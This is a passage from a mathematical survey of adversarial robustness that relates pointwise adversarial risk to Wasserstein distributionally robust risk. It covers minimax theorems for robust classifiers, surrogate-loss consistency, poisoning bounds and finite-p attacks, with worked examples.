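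For finite p, the payoff is the loss at x′ minus a multiple λ of d(x, x′)^p. Zhang and colleagues prove that their formula for V_p holds at all positive radii if and only if the principle holds for every λ > 0. For p = ∞, the payoff has no λ. It is ℓ(x′) if d(x, x′) < ε and minus infinity otherwise, so any γ that moves a positive share of the mass by ε or more has an expected payoff of minus infinity. The left side becomes the adversarial risk with moves strictly shorter than ε, and the right side becomes the highest loss that a randomised attack can cause with such moves. If the principle holds for this one payoff, the equality follows for the ball of distributions with W_∞ distance strictly below ε.

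To check the principle for all relevant payoffs at once, they reduce it to two conditions on the space and on P:

- **Measurable projection.** The shadow of a measurable set of pairs must have a probability under P. This is the step that rescued the enlargement of a Borel set.
- **Weak measurable selection.** Suppose each x comes with a nonempty set of allowed destinations, and the allowed pairs form a measurable set. Then some joint distribution in which x follows P must put all its mass on allowed pairs. The word "weak" refers to randomness, since the attacker may pick among the allowed destinations at random where ordinary selection theorems ask for a fixed map.

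Both conditions hold if P is the empirical distribution of a training sample. P then puts all its mass on finitely many points, and the probability of any set is the share of the sample it contains. The equality on the training sample therefore cannot fail for lack of measurability, whatever the loss. Both conditions also hold for every P on a complete separable metric space, which includes Euclidean space and hence images.

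For the closed ball, the theorem of Zhang and colleagues also assumes that the distance is continuous, so that some coupling moves points by at most ε almost surely.

### Ordinary networks

A network that alternates linear layers with continuous activations such as the ReLU is a continuous function of its input, and cross-entropy is a continuous function of the network's outputs, so the loss is continuous in the input. If x shifts by a small amount h, each point x′ in the old ball has a counterpart x′ + h in the new one, and the losses at the two points are nearly equal, uniformly over the ball. The maxima over the two balls are therefore nearly equal, so ℓ* is continuous. Every closed ball contains a worst point, all four definitions agree, and the W_∞ ball contains a worst distribution. Liu, Jiao and colleagues prove the equality under smoothness conditions in *Nonasymptotic Bounds for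 Adversarial Excess Risk under Misspecified Models* and use it to show that adversarial training is well defined.

Rounding or thresholding inside a network makes the loss discontinuous. The loss is still Borel, so the equality holds, but the ball may contain no distribution that attains the worst-case risk. For example, a model might output the fractional part of a number, with target 0 and the absolute error as the loss. The nominal distribution puts all its mass on 0.5, and ε = 0.5, so the attacker can reach every number from 0 to 1. The loss approaches 1 as the number approaches 1 from below, but it drops to 0 at 1. R(0.5) and V_∞(0.5) therefore both equal 1, but no distribution in the ball has an expected loss of 1, because the loss is below 1 everywhere on the interval.

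### Ties under the 0-1 loss

This kind of failure cannot happen for the 0-1 loss, because a function that takes only the values 0 and 1 always reaches its supremum over a ball. The boundary still affects the value of the risk. Frank and Niles-Weed use a common convention for two classes, where the model computes a number f(x) and predicts the label +1 if f(x) > 0 and −1 otherwise. A tie, f(x) = 0, is therefore an error for inputs with label +1 and correct for inputs with label −1. For a continuous f, the error region of label +1 includes its boundary and that of label −1 does not.

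No tie-breaking rule makes both error regions closed, because they are complements of each other, and in Euclidean space a set and its complement cannot both be closed unless one of them is empty. If a classifier uses both labels, its 0-1 loss is therefore never upper semicontinuous for both, and the theorem about upper semicontinuous losses does not apply. Pydi and Jog's separate result for the 0-1 loss, in the last row of the table, covers this case.

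Suppose f(x) = x, with one input at −1 labelled −1 and one at 1 labelled +1. With ε = 1, the attacker can move each input to 0 but not past it. Under the convention above, only the positive input becomes an error, so R(1) = 0.5. If ties count as errors for both labels, R(1) = 1, and if they never do, R(1) = 0. Under all three conventions, R(ε) is 0 for ε < 1 and 1 for ε > 1. V_∞(1) also changes with the convention and equals R(1) under each one. When many inputs lie exactly ε from the decision boundary, comparisons of robust error rates therefore need a fixed convention for ties.

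For finite p, by contrast, the boundary can affect whether any distribution attains the worst-case value, but not the value itself at positive radii. Suppose the only input is at 1 and the ball has W_1 radius 0.5. If 0 counts as an error, the attacker moves half of the mass to 0 and V_1(0.5) = 0.5. If only negative numbers are errors, the mass has to travel slightly further than 1, so slightly less than half of it can go. The supremum V_1(0.5) is still 0.5, but no distribution in the ball reaches it. The value stays the same because, as Zhang and colleagues show, the worst expected loss is a concave function of the p-th power of the radius and so has no jumps at positive radii.

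## Theorems that use the equality

Under the equality, the attacker chooses a single distribution from the W_∞ ball around the data distribution instead of perturbing each data point separately. Adversarial training then becomes a game in which a designer picks a model, an attacker picks a distribution, and the payoff is an ordinary expected loss. Researchers have used this game to characterise the most robust classifier, to determine which training losses lead to it, and to defend against tampered training data.

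### The best classifier for the worst pair

The Bayes error of a distribution is the lowest error rate any classifier can have on it. A classifier reaches it by giving each point its most probable label. If 30% of the cases at some point are positive, the best answer is "negative", which is wrong 30% of the time. The Bayes error is the average of these unavoidable error rates.

With two classes, let P₋ and P₊ be the distributions of the negative and positive inputs. The attacker may replace them with any pair (Q₋, Q₊) in which each distribution lies within W_∞ distance ε of the original. The share of each label stays the same. For the 0-1 loss, Pydi and Jog proved in 2022 that

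min over classifiers of R(ε) = max over pairs of the Bayes error of (Q₋, Q₊).

By the equality, R(ε) is the largest ordinary error of the classifier over all pairs, so the left side is a minimum of maxima. The right side is a maximum of minima, because the attacker chooses a pair first and the designer replies with the best classifier for it, whose error is the Bayes error of that pair. The designer can do no worse by choosing second, so the right side cannot exceed the left. The theorem adds that the two sides are equal.

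In Euclidean space, Pydi and Jog derive this from a property of enlarged sets. Let v(A) be the probability that an input lies in the enlargement of A, the set of points within ε of A. The enlargement of A ∪ B is the union of the two enlargements, and the enlargement of A ∩ B lies inside their intersection, so v(A ∪ B) + v(A ∩ B) ≤ v(A) + v(B). Peter Huber and Volker Strassen developed a minimax theory for functions that satisfy this inequality in 1973, for statistical tests on contaminated data.

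The earlier sample has negative points at −2 and −0.3 and positive points at 0.4 and 1.5. With ε = 0.5, the attacker can move −0.3 and 0.4 to the same place, 0.05. Any classifier then gets one of the two wrong, so the Bayes error is 1/4. A threshold at 0.25 classifies every point except 0.4 correctly under any allowed attack, so its adversarial risk is also 1/4, the lowest any classifier can achieve.

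Such a pair of choices is an equilibrium, meaning neither player gains by changing their own choice alone. Pydi and Jog prove that one always exists in Euclidean space. The robust classifier is therefore also a best ordinary classifier for one worst-case pair of class distributions. But a best ordinary classifier for that pair need not be robust. A classifier with its threshold at 0 also has an error of 1/4 on the pair above, but its adversarial risk is 1/2, since the attacker can push −0.3 and 0.4 across 0 in opposite directions. Finding the worst-case data and training an ordinary classifier on them therefore does not guarantee a robust classifier.

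Frank (2025), in *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification*, works out the worst-case pair of distributions for two equally common classes with normal distributions of the same variance. If ε is less than half the distance between the means, the attacker shifts each class by ε towards the other. With means −1 and 1, a standard deviation of 2 and ε = 0.5, the shifted means are −0.5 and 0.5. The best threshold is 0 with or without the attacker, but the attack raises the lowest possible error from 31% to 40%.

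The theorem compares all measurable classifiers, so a network that cannot represent the best one may have a higher risk. Frank and Niles-Weed (2023), in *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification*, remove the requirement that the data have a density. Outside Euclidean space, Pydi and Jog prove that the two sides are equal, assuming that any two points have a midpoint. Their proof uses an optimal transport formula for the lowest achievable risk, and the attacker makes inputs of opposite classes indistinguishable by moving them to a midpoint. In this setting a best classifier may not exist, but there are classifiers whose risk is arbitrarily close to the optimum.

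### Three or more classes

With two classes, randomising the classifier does not lower the optimal adversarial risk. Under attack, any randomised classifier has error at least the Bayes error on the worst-case pair of distributions, and some deterministic classifier achieves that error.

Randomising can reduce adversarial risk when there are three classes. Suppose one input of each class lies at each corner of a triangle with sides of length 1, and let ε = 0.55. Any two of the ε-balls overlap, but no point lies in all three, because the centre is 0.577 from each corner. A deterministic classifier must choose one label at each point of an overlap, so it protects at most one input and has an adversarial risk of at least 2/3. A soft classifier, which outputs a probability for each label, can give 1/2 to each of the two competing labels in every overlap. Its expected error under attack is then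 1/2. The attacker can force an error of at least 1/2 by moving half of each input's mass to the midpoint of each adjacent side. The minimax equality therefore holds for soft classifiers in this example and fails for deterministic ones.

García Trillos and García Trillos (2025), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions*, study soft classifiers with any finite number of classes. The attacker incurs no penalty for moves of length up to ε and an infinite penalty for longer ones. This restates the W_∞ constraint, so by the equality their game is adversarial training. Earlier results of this kind covered the 0-1 loss. Theirs cover every loss that is convex in the predicted probabilities, including cross-entropy, on locally compact spaces such as Euclidean space.

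They replace the game with a dual problem that has the same value. For a finite sample, the dual is a convex problem with finitely many variables. Its value is a lower bound on the adversarial risk of every model on that sample, whatever its architecture. Leaving out the constraints that link large groups of classes reduces the computation and loosens the bound, which remains valid.

The 0-1 value is also a lower bound for cross-entropy, because −log v is at least 1 − v for any probability v, but the bound can be far from sharp. In the triangle, it is 0.5, while the lowest adversarial cross-entropy is log 2, about 0.693. The dual alone does not give a best classifier for a fixed budget ε, because García Trillos and García Trillos assume that the function they construct is measurable. According to *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (2026), García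 Trillos and other co-workers had already proved that best multiclass classifiers exist. *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* (2026) uses optimal transport to prove central limit theorems.

### Training losses that miss the robust classifier

Programmers cannot minimise the 0-1 loss directly, so they train on a smooth surrogate. For two classes labelled y = −1 and y = +1, the model outputs a number f(x) and predicts +1 when f(x) > 0. The surrogate loss is φ(y f(x)), where φ is continuous, never increases and tends to 0 as its argument grows. The logistic loss φ(α) = log(1 + e^{−α}) is cross-entropy for two classes.

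A surrogate is useful if minimising it also minimises the classification error. Frank and Niles-Weed's 2023 paper defines φ as adversarially consistent if this holds in the limit for every data distribution: whenever the adversarial φ-risks of a sequence of models approach their minimum, so do the adversarial errors. They prove that φ has this property exactly when

min over α of ½ φ(α) + ½ φ(−α) < φ(0).

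The left side is the lowest expected loss at a point where both labels are equally probable. The condition means that some output that favors one label has a lower expected loss there than an output of 0.

No convex loss satisfies this condition, because convexity keeps the average of φ(α) and φ(−α) from falling below φ(0). This excludes the logistic, hinge and exponential losses, all of which are consistent when there is no attacker. Laurent Meunier and co-workers had already shown in 2022 that convex losses are not consistent when there is one. The condition holds for the ρ-margin loss, min(1, max(1 − α/ρ, 0)), and for a sigmoid shifted to the right.

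The W_∞ ball is what makes the proof possible. In ordinary training, one can find the best output at each x separately, from the probability that its label is positive. Under attack this is impossible, since the output at x′ affects the loss of every input within ε of x′. In their 2022 paper, Frank and Niles-Weed use the equality to write the adversarial φ-risk as the largest ordinary φ-risk over pairs in the W_∞ balls. They then prove that the minimum over models and the maximum over pairs can change places. This holds for any data distribution in Euclidean space. A model f and a pair (Q₋, Q₊) are both optimal exactly when two conditions hold:

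1. The pair is a worst attack on f.
2. At almost every point of the pair, f has the output with the lowest expected φ-loss.

The second condition concerns single points, so the ordinary theory of surrogates applies to the worst-case pair.

The four-point sample shows how a convex loss fails. The balls around −0.3 and 0.4 overlap between −0.1 and 0.2, and the worst-case pair has a tie there. Suppose the model's output is large and has the correct sign everywhere else, so that the points at −2 and 1.5 contribute almost nothing to the loss.

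| Output in the overlap | Adversarial error | Adversarial logistic loss | Adversarial ρ-margin loss, ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0.347 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 × (x − 0.05) | 50% | 0.350 | 0.50 |
| −1 | 25% | 0.407 | 0.25 |

The second model changes sign inside the overlap, so the attacker can make it misclassify both points. Flattening its slope brings the logistic loss arbitrarily close to its minimum of 0.347, but the error stays at 50%. The ρ-margin loss of such models stays at 0.50, twice its minimum, so no sequence of them can approach that minimum. In Frank and Niles-Weed's own counterexample, both classes are spread evenly over the same small ball, and the loss approaches its minimum while the adversarial error stays at 100%. Always predicting the same label would give an error of 50%.

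Frank (2024), in *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier*, determines when such failures occur. An adversarial Bayes classifier is one with the lowest adversarial risk, and there may be several. Each can be described by the set of inputs it labels positive. Two of them are equivalent up to degeneracy if every set that contains their intersection and lies within their union is also optimal. Frank proves that if the inputs have a density, any of the usual convex losses is adversarially consistent for that distribution exactly when all adversarial Bayes classifiers are equivalent in this sense. In the game, this means that some worst-case pair gives ties zero probability.

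For the two normal distributions with means −1 and 1, the condition holds exactly when ε < 1. When ε ≥ 1, the attacker can move both classes onto the same distribution. Always answering "positive" and always answering "negative" are then both optimal, but most classifiers between them are not. If the means are equal and the variances differ, the condition holds for every ε. Frank also describes a distribution for which the condition fails at every positive ε, even though the best ordinary classifier is unique. A general test for well-behaved distributions remains an open problem.

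Consistency concerns only the limit, and Frank's 2025 paper adds rates of convergence. Suppose that under some worst-case pair the probability of a positive label is always at least a away from 1/2. Then the excess adversarial error, the amount above its minimum, is at most K times the excess adversarial loss. For the logistic loss, K is about 20 when a = 1/4, so an excess loss of 0.01 would allow an excess error of up to about 20 percentage points, though a smaller K may be possible. K grows without limit as a approaches 0.

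If an attack on an input succeeds, the output has the wrong sign or is 0 somewhere in the input's ball, so the worst loss there is at least φ(0). The adversarial error is therefore at most the adversarial loss divided by φ(0). For the logistic loss, an adversarial loss of 0.07 implies an error of at most about 10%. The bound holds for any data, but it is more useful when a gap of more than 2ε separates the classes, because the loss can get arbitrarily close to 0 only in that case.

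These theorems allow every measurable function as a model. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) proves bounds for restricted families of models and for classification with several classes, including bounds for smooth losses designed for adversarial training. Even when the loss is consistent, a model with a lower surrogate risk does not always have a lower error, as *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025) points out. In the table, the third model has a higher logistic loss than the second but half its error.

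Frank and Niles-Weed also use the 2022 minimax theorem to suggest why adversarial examples made for one network often fool another. A worst-case pair is an optimal attack on every minimiser of the adversarial φ-risk, so it depends on the data rather than the model. Two networks close to the minimum should therefore be vulnerable to the same perturbations. This is a conjecture for trained networks, since they may be far from the minimum. When Frank and Niles-Weed wrote, nobody had a method for computing the optimal attack. The argument also doesn't explain transfer between networks trained without an attacker.

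### Poisoned training data

So far the attacker has changed the inputs that a finished model receives. Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, consider an attacker who slightly changes the training inputs, leaving their labels correct, so that the resulting model does badly on clean data. Let P be the clean distribution and P̂ the poisoned one, with W_∞(P, P̂) ≤ ε. For any model, the expected loss on clean data is at most the adversarial risk on poisoned data:

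1. W_∞ is symmetric, because one can reverse any transport plan. So P lies in the W_∞ ball of radius ε around P̂.
2. The expected loss under P is therefore at most the largest expected loss over that ball.
3. By the equality, this largest loss is the adversarial risk R(ε) computed on P̂.

The bound assumes nothing about the model, and the loss only has to meet the conditions of the equality. The bound needs only the inequality V_∞(ε) ≤ R(ε). The triangle inequality extends the bound to attacks on the trained model. The adversarial risk on clean data with budget δ is then at most the adversarial risk on poisoned data with budget ε + δ.

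Tao and colleagues illustrate the attack with two classes whose inputs have one strong feature, with mean 1 or −1, and d weak features, with mean η or −η. The label determines the signs, and all features have the same variance. An attacker who can shift each feature by 2η can reverse the sign of every weak mean. With a standard deviation of 1, η = 0.01 and d = 20,000, the best classifier for the clean data has an error of 4% on clean data, and the best one for the poisoned data has an error of 72% on clean data. The linear classifier with the lowest adversarial risk on the poisoned data uses only the strong feature. Its adversarial risk there is 16.4%, and its error on clean data is 15.9%, just below that bound.

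In their experiments on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, ordinary training on clean images gave a test accuracy of 94.6%. On six poisoned versions, with each pixel value changed by up to 8/255, it gave between 9.4% and 61.4%, while adversarial training gave between 82.8% and 86.7%. Adding random noise to the training images helped little. When the training images were clean, adversarial training lowered the accuracy from 94.6% to 85.2%.

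The guarantee requires a defender's budget at least as large as the attacker's, and a larger budget loosens the bound. In practice, the best budget was often smaller than the attacker's. Tao and colleagues tested defences against five attacks with a Euclidean budget of 0.5. The best defence used a budget of about 0.4 for two of the attacks and about 0.25 for two others. Against the fifth, a budget of about 0.1 was enough to reduce the damage significantly.

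The choice of distance matters as much. In one dataset, each image has a handwritten digit above a photograph of a car or truck, and ordinary networks learn to look only at the digit. When Tao and colleagues randomised the digits, the accuracy of one such network fell to 49%. Adversarial training that let every pixel change by up to 0.3 gave 52%, while adversarial training that allowed any change to the digit and none to the photograph gave 91%.

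The bound can also be too loose to be useful. Any distribution within ε of P̂ is within 2ε of P, so the adversarial risk on P̂ is at most the adversarial risk on P with budget 2ε. The defender is therefore guaranteed a good model only if some model resists attacks of size 2ε on clean data. If the classes are less than 2ε apart, the attacker may be able to swap them.

The theorem does not cover attackers who change labels. It also does not cover those who replace even 1% of the images with very different ones, because W_∞ depends on the longest move. Applied to a training set, it bounds the average loss on the clean version of that set, but accuracy on new images still depends on generalisation. Because training uses approximate attacks, a low training loss does not by itself guarantee a low clean loss. Tao and colleagues add that if a defender processes the examples in a fixed order, the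 attacker can also exploit that order, which can carry information that a distribution does not record.

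## Finite-p balls and the uneven spending of the budget

In a W_p ball with finite p, the attacker can use little of the budget on some inputs and move others much farther than ε, so V_p(ε) is usually larger than R(ε). The gap shrinks to zero as p grows if the loss has no jump just beyond distance ε and does not grow too fast far from the data.

### The inequality and the unspent budget

The map T from the proof of the equality moves no input farther than ε, so the distribution it produces, whose expected loss is R(ε), lies in the W_p ball for every p. Hence

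V_p(ε) ≥ R(ε) for every p ≥ 1.

Staib and Jegelka conclude that a model with low loss against the distributional adversary has a loss at least as low against the pointwise adversary with the same ε.

A low adversarial risk gives no such guarantee for V_p. Suppose that every input lies exactly 2ε from the error region and the loss is the 0-1 loss. A pointwise adversary cannot reach the error region, so R(ε) = 0. A distributional adversary can move a share s of the mass into the error region. This uses s × (2ε)^p of the budget ε^p, so s can be as large as 2^{−p}. The worst-case error is then 50% for p = 1, 25% for p = 2 and 6% for p = 4. For any model that uses at least two labels, V_p(ε) is positive at every positive radius, because some wrong answer always lies at a finite distance and the budget always allows a small enough share of the mass to move there.

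The extra loss comes from budget that T leaves unused. In the four-point example, the points lie at distances 0.05, 0.15, 0.30 and 0.60 from the error region, and ε = 0.2. T moves only the first two points. For p = 2, its average squared distance is (0.0025 + 0.0225)/4 = 0.00625, while the W_2 ball allows 0.04. A distributional adversary can use the remaining 84% of the budget on the third and fourth points, which a pointwise adversary cannot move into the error region.

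### Cheapest errors first

Under the 0-1 loss, moving an input deeper into the error region uses more of the budget and gains nothing. The attacker therefore either leaves an input in place or moves it to the nearest error, which uses budget equal to the p-th power of that distance. Every correctly classified input brings the same gain, so the attacker starts with those closest to an error and continues until the budget runs out. If the remaining budget is too small to move the whole of the last input, the attacker moves only part of its mass. Gao and Kleywegt (2016) describe this greedy procedure in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*. It solves a fractional knapsack problem, in which one fills a bag of limited capacity and may cut items into pieces.

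In multiples of ε, the four points' distances are 0.25, 0.75, 1.5 and 3. The average of the p-th powers of the distances moved may not exceed 1, so the four points share a budget of 4.

| p | Cost of moving each point | Points moved whole | Budget left | Share of the next point moved | V_p(0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25, 0.75, 1.5, 3 | Three, for 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.5/3 = 0.5 | 3.5/4 = 0.875 |
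| 2 | 0.0625, 0.5625, 2.25, 9 | Three, for 2.875 | 1.125 | 1.125/9 = 0.125 | 3.125/4 = 0.781 |
| 4 | 0.004, 0.316, 5.06, 81 | Two, for 0.320 | 3.680 | 3.680/5.06 = 0.727 | 2.727/4 = 0.682 |
| 10 | 0.000001, 0.056, 57.7, 59,049 | Two, for 0.056 | 3.944 | 3.944/57.7 = 0.068 | 2.068/4 = 0.517 |
| ∞ | Free up to 1, impossible beyond | Two | None to transfer | 0 | 2/4 = 0.5 |

Raising p makes moves shorter than ε use less of the budget and moves longer than ε use more. At p = 10 the first two points use almost none of it, but that saving is small next to the increase for the third point, from 1.5 to 57.7. As p goes to infinity, the constraint approaches that of the W_∞ ball.

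Running the same calculation backwards gives the radius the attacker needs to force a given error rate. To force an error of 50% in the W_2 ball, the attacker needs an average squared distance of 0.00625, or a radius of 0.079. To force 100%, they need a radius of 0.34. The pointwise adversary needs radii of 0.15 and 0.60 for the same two error rates. Zhang and colleagues state the general rule for chance constraints in terms of the conditional value-at-risk, a measure from finance that averages over the worst share of cases. The worst-case error stays at or below β as long as moving the most vulnerable share β of the data into error would use at least the whole budget ε^p.

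For the 0-1 loss, the distances to the error region therefore determine both risks. R(ε) is the share of the data within distance ε of that region, so the curve of R over all radii contains the same information as the list of distances. V_p can be calculated from the whole curve but not from R at a single radius. Two models with the same adversarial error at ε = 8/255 can have very different values of V_2(8/255) if one has many inputs just beyond that distance from its error region and the other has none.

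The rule also describes the best classifier for p = 1. According to *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity* (2020), the classifiers with the lowest worst-case error ρ are exactly those that maximise the conditional value-at-risk, at level ρ, of the distance to misclassification, which is the average distance over the share ρ of the data closest to misclassification. Inputs outside that share do not affect the comparison, because the attacker's budget runs out before reaching them.

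For a neural network, allocating the budget is easy once the distances are known. But computing the distances exactly is hard, as *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* notes, so attacks on networks use estimates.

### One price for distance

With other losses, the attacker has more choices than moving an input or leaving it, and the allocation is harder to see. The dual formula handles all losses in the same way:

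V_p(ε) = min over λ ≥ 0 of ( λ ε^p + E_{(x,y)∼P}[ max_{x′} ( ℓ(x′, y) − λ ‖x′ − x‖^p ) ] ).

The multiplier λ sets a penalty of λd^p for moving any input a distance d. The attacker may move an input as far as they like, but a move is worthwhile only if it raises the loss by more than the penalty. The term λε^p is the average penalty when the attacker uses the whole budget, which is an average d^p of ε^p.

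One half of the formula takes a line to prove. Let Q be any distribution in the ball and π a coupling of P and Q whose average p-th power is at most ε^p. For any λ ≥ 0,

E_Q[ℓ] = E_π[ ℓ(x′, y) − λ‖x′ − x‖^p ] + λ E_π[ ‖x′ − x‖^p ].

The first term on the right is at most the expected maximum in the formula, and the second is at most λε^p. So every multiplier λ ≥ 0 gives an upper bound on V_p(ε).

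Let v(b) be the largest expected loss that the attacker can cause with a budget b = ε^p. If one distribution uses a budget of b₁ and another uses b₂, an equal mixture of the two has the average of their losses and uses at most the average of their budgets. The function v is therefore concave, so at every positive b it equals the minimum of its tangent lines. The expression inside the minimum is the tangent line with slope λ, so some λ makes the bound exact. Zhang and colleagues build their proof on the concavity of v. The minimizing λ is the rate at which the largest loss grows with the budget.

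This argument fails for p = ∞. If one plan moves mass by up to 0.1 and another by up to 0.3, their mixture moves mass by up to 0.3, not 0.2. V_∞ need not be concave, and it can jump, as in the four-point example.

With the 0-1 loss, an input at distance d from the error region contributes max(0, 1 − λd^p) to the expectation. For p = 2 and the four points, the best price is λ = 1/0.36 = 2.78, at which the fourth point costs exactly as much as it gains:

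| Distance | Gain | Price of the move, 2.78 × distance² | Gain minus price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 0.007 | 0.993 |
| 0.15 | 1 | 0.0625 | 0.9375 |
| 0.30 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.60 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The last column averages 0.670. Adding λε² = 0.111 gives 0.781, which matches the greedy calculation. Setting λ = 4 gives 0.795 and λ = 2 gives 0.8425, which are valid but looser bounds. At the best λ, the attacker is indifferent about the fourth point, which is the one they split.

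In *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015) proved the formula for p = 1 when the nominal distribution is the empirical distribution of a training sample and the loss is the maximum of finitely many concave functions. In that case, they turned it into a convex program of finite size. Gao and Kleywegt proved it for every finite p, any nominal distribution and any upper semicontinuous loss. In training, Sinha and colleagues fix λ instead of ε, which *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) describes as a common practical variant.

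For a given λ, the maximum separates into one problem for each input, as in the adversarial risk. R(ε) limits each x′ to a ball, while the dual penalizes distance. The inputs affect one another only through λ, which is the same for all of them. If many inputs lie close to the error region, the attacker can cause many errors with small moves. The optimal λ is then large, and the penalty for moving the more distant inputs outweighs the gain.

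### The worst distribution for a finite sample

When P is the empirical distribution of n points and a worst distribution exists, Gao and Kleywegt show that there is one that moves n − 1 of the points without splitting them, each to a location that maximises ℓ(x′, y) − λ‖x′ − x‖^p, where λ is the optimal dual multiplier. It may split the remaining point between two locations that tie for that maximum, so it has at most n + 1 locations.

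If the attacker has a finite list of candidate locations for each point and only chooses how much mass to send to each, the problem is a linear program. Some optimal solution then has no more positive weights than there are constraints. Each of the n points has a constraint on its total mass, and the shared budget adds one more, so at most n + 1 weights are positive. Each point has at least one positive weight, so at most one point can be split between two locations. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* uses this count for its attacks. For p = ∞, each point has its own distance cap instead of a share in a common budget, so the extra constraint disappears and no point needs to be split.

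Gao and Kleywegt's corresponding result for a general nominal distribution is that some worst distribution is a mixture of two maps. The attacker tosses a biased coin for each input and applies one map or the other. Randomising can therefore help the attacker for finite p, unlike for p = ∞, because it lets them spend the budget exactly.

Splitting never helps if the loss is concave in the input and the input space is convex. The attacker can replace the two locations with their weighted average, where the loss is at least the same weighted average of the two losses. This uses no more of the budget because the p-th power of a norm is convex. Neural network losses are generally not concave in the input, so splitting may help the attacker there.

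The split matters little in large samples. Staib and Jegelka consider an attacker who chooses all the new inputs x′₁, …, x′ₙ together, without splitting any, subject to

(1/n) Σ ‖x′ᵢ − xᵢ‖^p ≤ ε^p.

Their Lemma 3.1, a simplified form of a result by Gao and Kleywegt, assumes that the loss is L-Lipschitz, meaning that it changes by at most L times the distance moved. The best unsplit attack then comes within LD/n of V_p(ε), where D is the farthest that any single point moves. To see why, take the worst distribution and send all the mass of the split point to the nearer of its two locations, which stays within the budget. The loss there is at least the loss at the original input, since the attacker would otherwise have left that mass in place. The loss at the farther location exceeds the original loss by at most LD. The change therefore lowers the loss by at most LD on a point that carries 1/n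 of the mass.

With L = 10, D = 1 and 50,000 images, the error term is 0.0002. For losses between 0 and 1, the same argument gives an error of at most 1/n without a Lipschitz condition. In the four-point example, unsplit attacks reach 0.75 for p = 1 and p = 2, and 0.5 for p = 4 and p = 10, all within 1/4 of the exact values. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019) states that the unsplit attack gives a lower bound on the worst-case risk for any sample and any loss.

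The term LD/n is useful only if D is finite, and D may be infinite when p = 1. Gao and Kleywegt give an example with a single input at 0, where inputs can be any non-negative number and the loss is max(0, x − a) for some a > 0. Take a = 1 and ε = 0.5. An attacker who moves all the mass can move it only to 0.5, where the loss is 0. An attacker who moves a small share s to 0.5/s causes an average loss of 0.5 − s, which approaches 0.5 as s shrinks. V_1(0.5) is 0.5, while R(0.5) is 0, but no distribution attains V_1(0.5) and no finite D bounds the moves. On a bounded set of inputs, such as images with pixel values between 0 and 1, D cannot exceed the largest distance between two inputs.

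Yue, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2020) prove in *On Linear Optimization over Wasserstein Balls* that the balls are weakly compact under mild conditions, so every sequence of distributions in a ball has a subsequence that converges weakly to a member of that ball. They also give necessary and sufficient conditions for a worst-case distribution to exist, which are easier to check than earlier ones.

Worst-case distributions also waste no distance when the budget is tight. If two inputs with the same label could swap destinations and lower the total transport cost, the attacker could produce the same distribution and use the leftover budget elsewhere. A transport plan is called cyclically monotone when no exchange among any group of inputs lowers this cost. *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* uses this property to narrow the attacker's search in the version with a fixed penalty on transport cost. In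 the W_∞ ball, the attacker has no such reason to save distance, because the constraint limits how far each input moves and not the total.

### When V_p approaches R

Since the W_p balls shrink as p grows, V_p(ε) decreases to a limit that is at least R(ε). For losses between 0 and 1, the following argument bounds the excess over R(ε). Let r be any distance greater than ε, let Q be in the W_p ball, and let π be a coupling for which the average p-th power of the distance moved is at most ε^p.

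1. By Markov's inequality, the share of mass that π moves farther than r is at most ε^p/r^p. Otherwise this mass alone would exceed the budget.
2. The loss from this mass is at most 1 per unit.
3. The rest of the mass moves by at most r, so its loss is at most the worst loss within distance r of where it started. Averaged over P, this contributes at most R(r).

Adding the two contributions gives

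V_p(ε) ≤ R(r) + (ε/r)^p for every r > ε.

In the four-point example with ε = 0.2, R(r) stays at 0.5 until r reaches 0.30. Taking r just below 0.30 gives V_10(0.2) ≤ 0.5 + (2/3)^10 ≈ 0.517, which agrees with the exact value to three decimals. For p = 4, the same r gives a bound of 0.698, while the exact value is 0.682. For p = 2, the best choice is r just below 0.60, which gives a bound of 0.861, while the exact value is 0.781. For p = 1, the bound is no better than the trivial bound of 1.

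The second term vanishes as p goes to infinity, so the limit of V_p(ε) is at most R(r) for every r > ε. Conversely, V_p(r) ≥ R(r), and V_p is continuous at positive radii because of the concavity above, so V_p(ε) is at least the limit of R(r) as r falls to ε. Together these two facts identify the limit exactly:

lim_{p→∞} V_p(ε) = lim_{r↓ε} R(r).

V_p(ε) therefore tends to R(ε) if and only if the adversarial risk does not jump immediately to the right of ε. In Euclidean space, it cannot jump there if the loss is upper semicontinuous, because the worst loss over a slightly larger closed ball then tends to the worst loss over the original ball as the larger one shrinks to it. This covers all continuous losses between 0 and 1, as well as the 0-1 loss of a network with continuous outputs if ties count as errors for every label, the convention in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*. If the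 inputs have a density, the adversarial risk for the 0-1 loss does not jump under any convention for ties, because the inputs exactly ε from the error region have probability zero.

The limit can fail when all the mass is at 0 and the loss is 1 at distances strictly greater than ε and 0 elsewhere. The W_∞ ball allows no mass beyond ε, so V_∞(ε) = R(ε) = 0. For finite p, the attacker can move a share s = (ε/(ε + δ))^p of the mass to distance ε + δ and leave the rest at 0. This uses the budget exactly, and s tends to 1 as δ tends to 0. For ε = 0.2, p = 10 and δ = 0.001, the share is already 95%. Thus V_p(ε) = 1 for every finite p, and the gap between V_p(ε) and R(ε) is 1, the largest possible.

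Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn use a similar example at radius zero, with all the mass at 0. The loss is 0 at that point and 1 everywhere else, so the worst-case loss is 1 at every positive radius and 0 at radius zero. Zhang and colleagues point out that the dual formula also fails at radius zero in such a case, since its right-hand side is 1.

How fast V_p approaches R depends on how much R rises just beyond ε. If R does not rise between ε and 1.5ε, the excess is below 0.01 from p = 12 onwards. If R stays constant only up to 1.1ε, the same bound requires p of at least 49. V_p can therefore be much higher than R, even at seemingly large p, if many inputs are just outside the attacker's reach.

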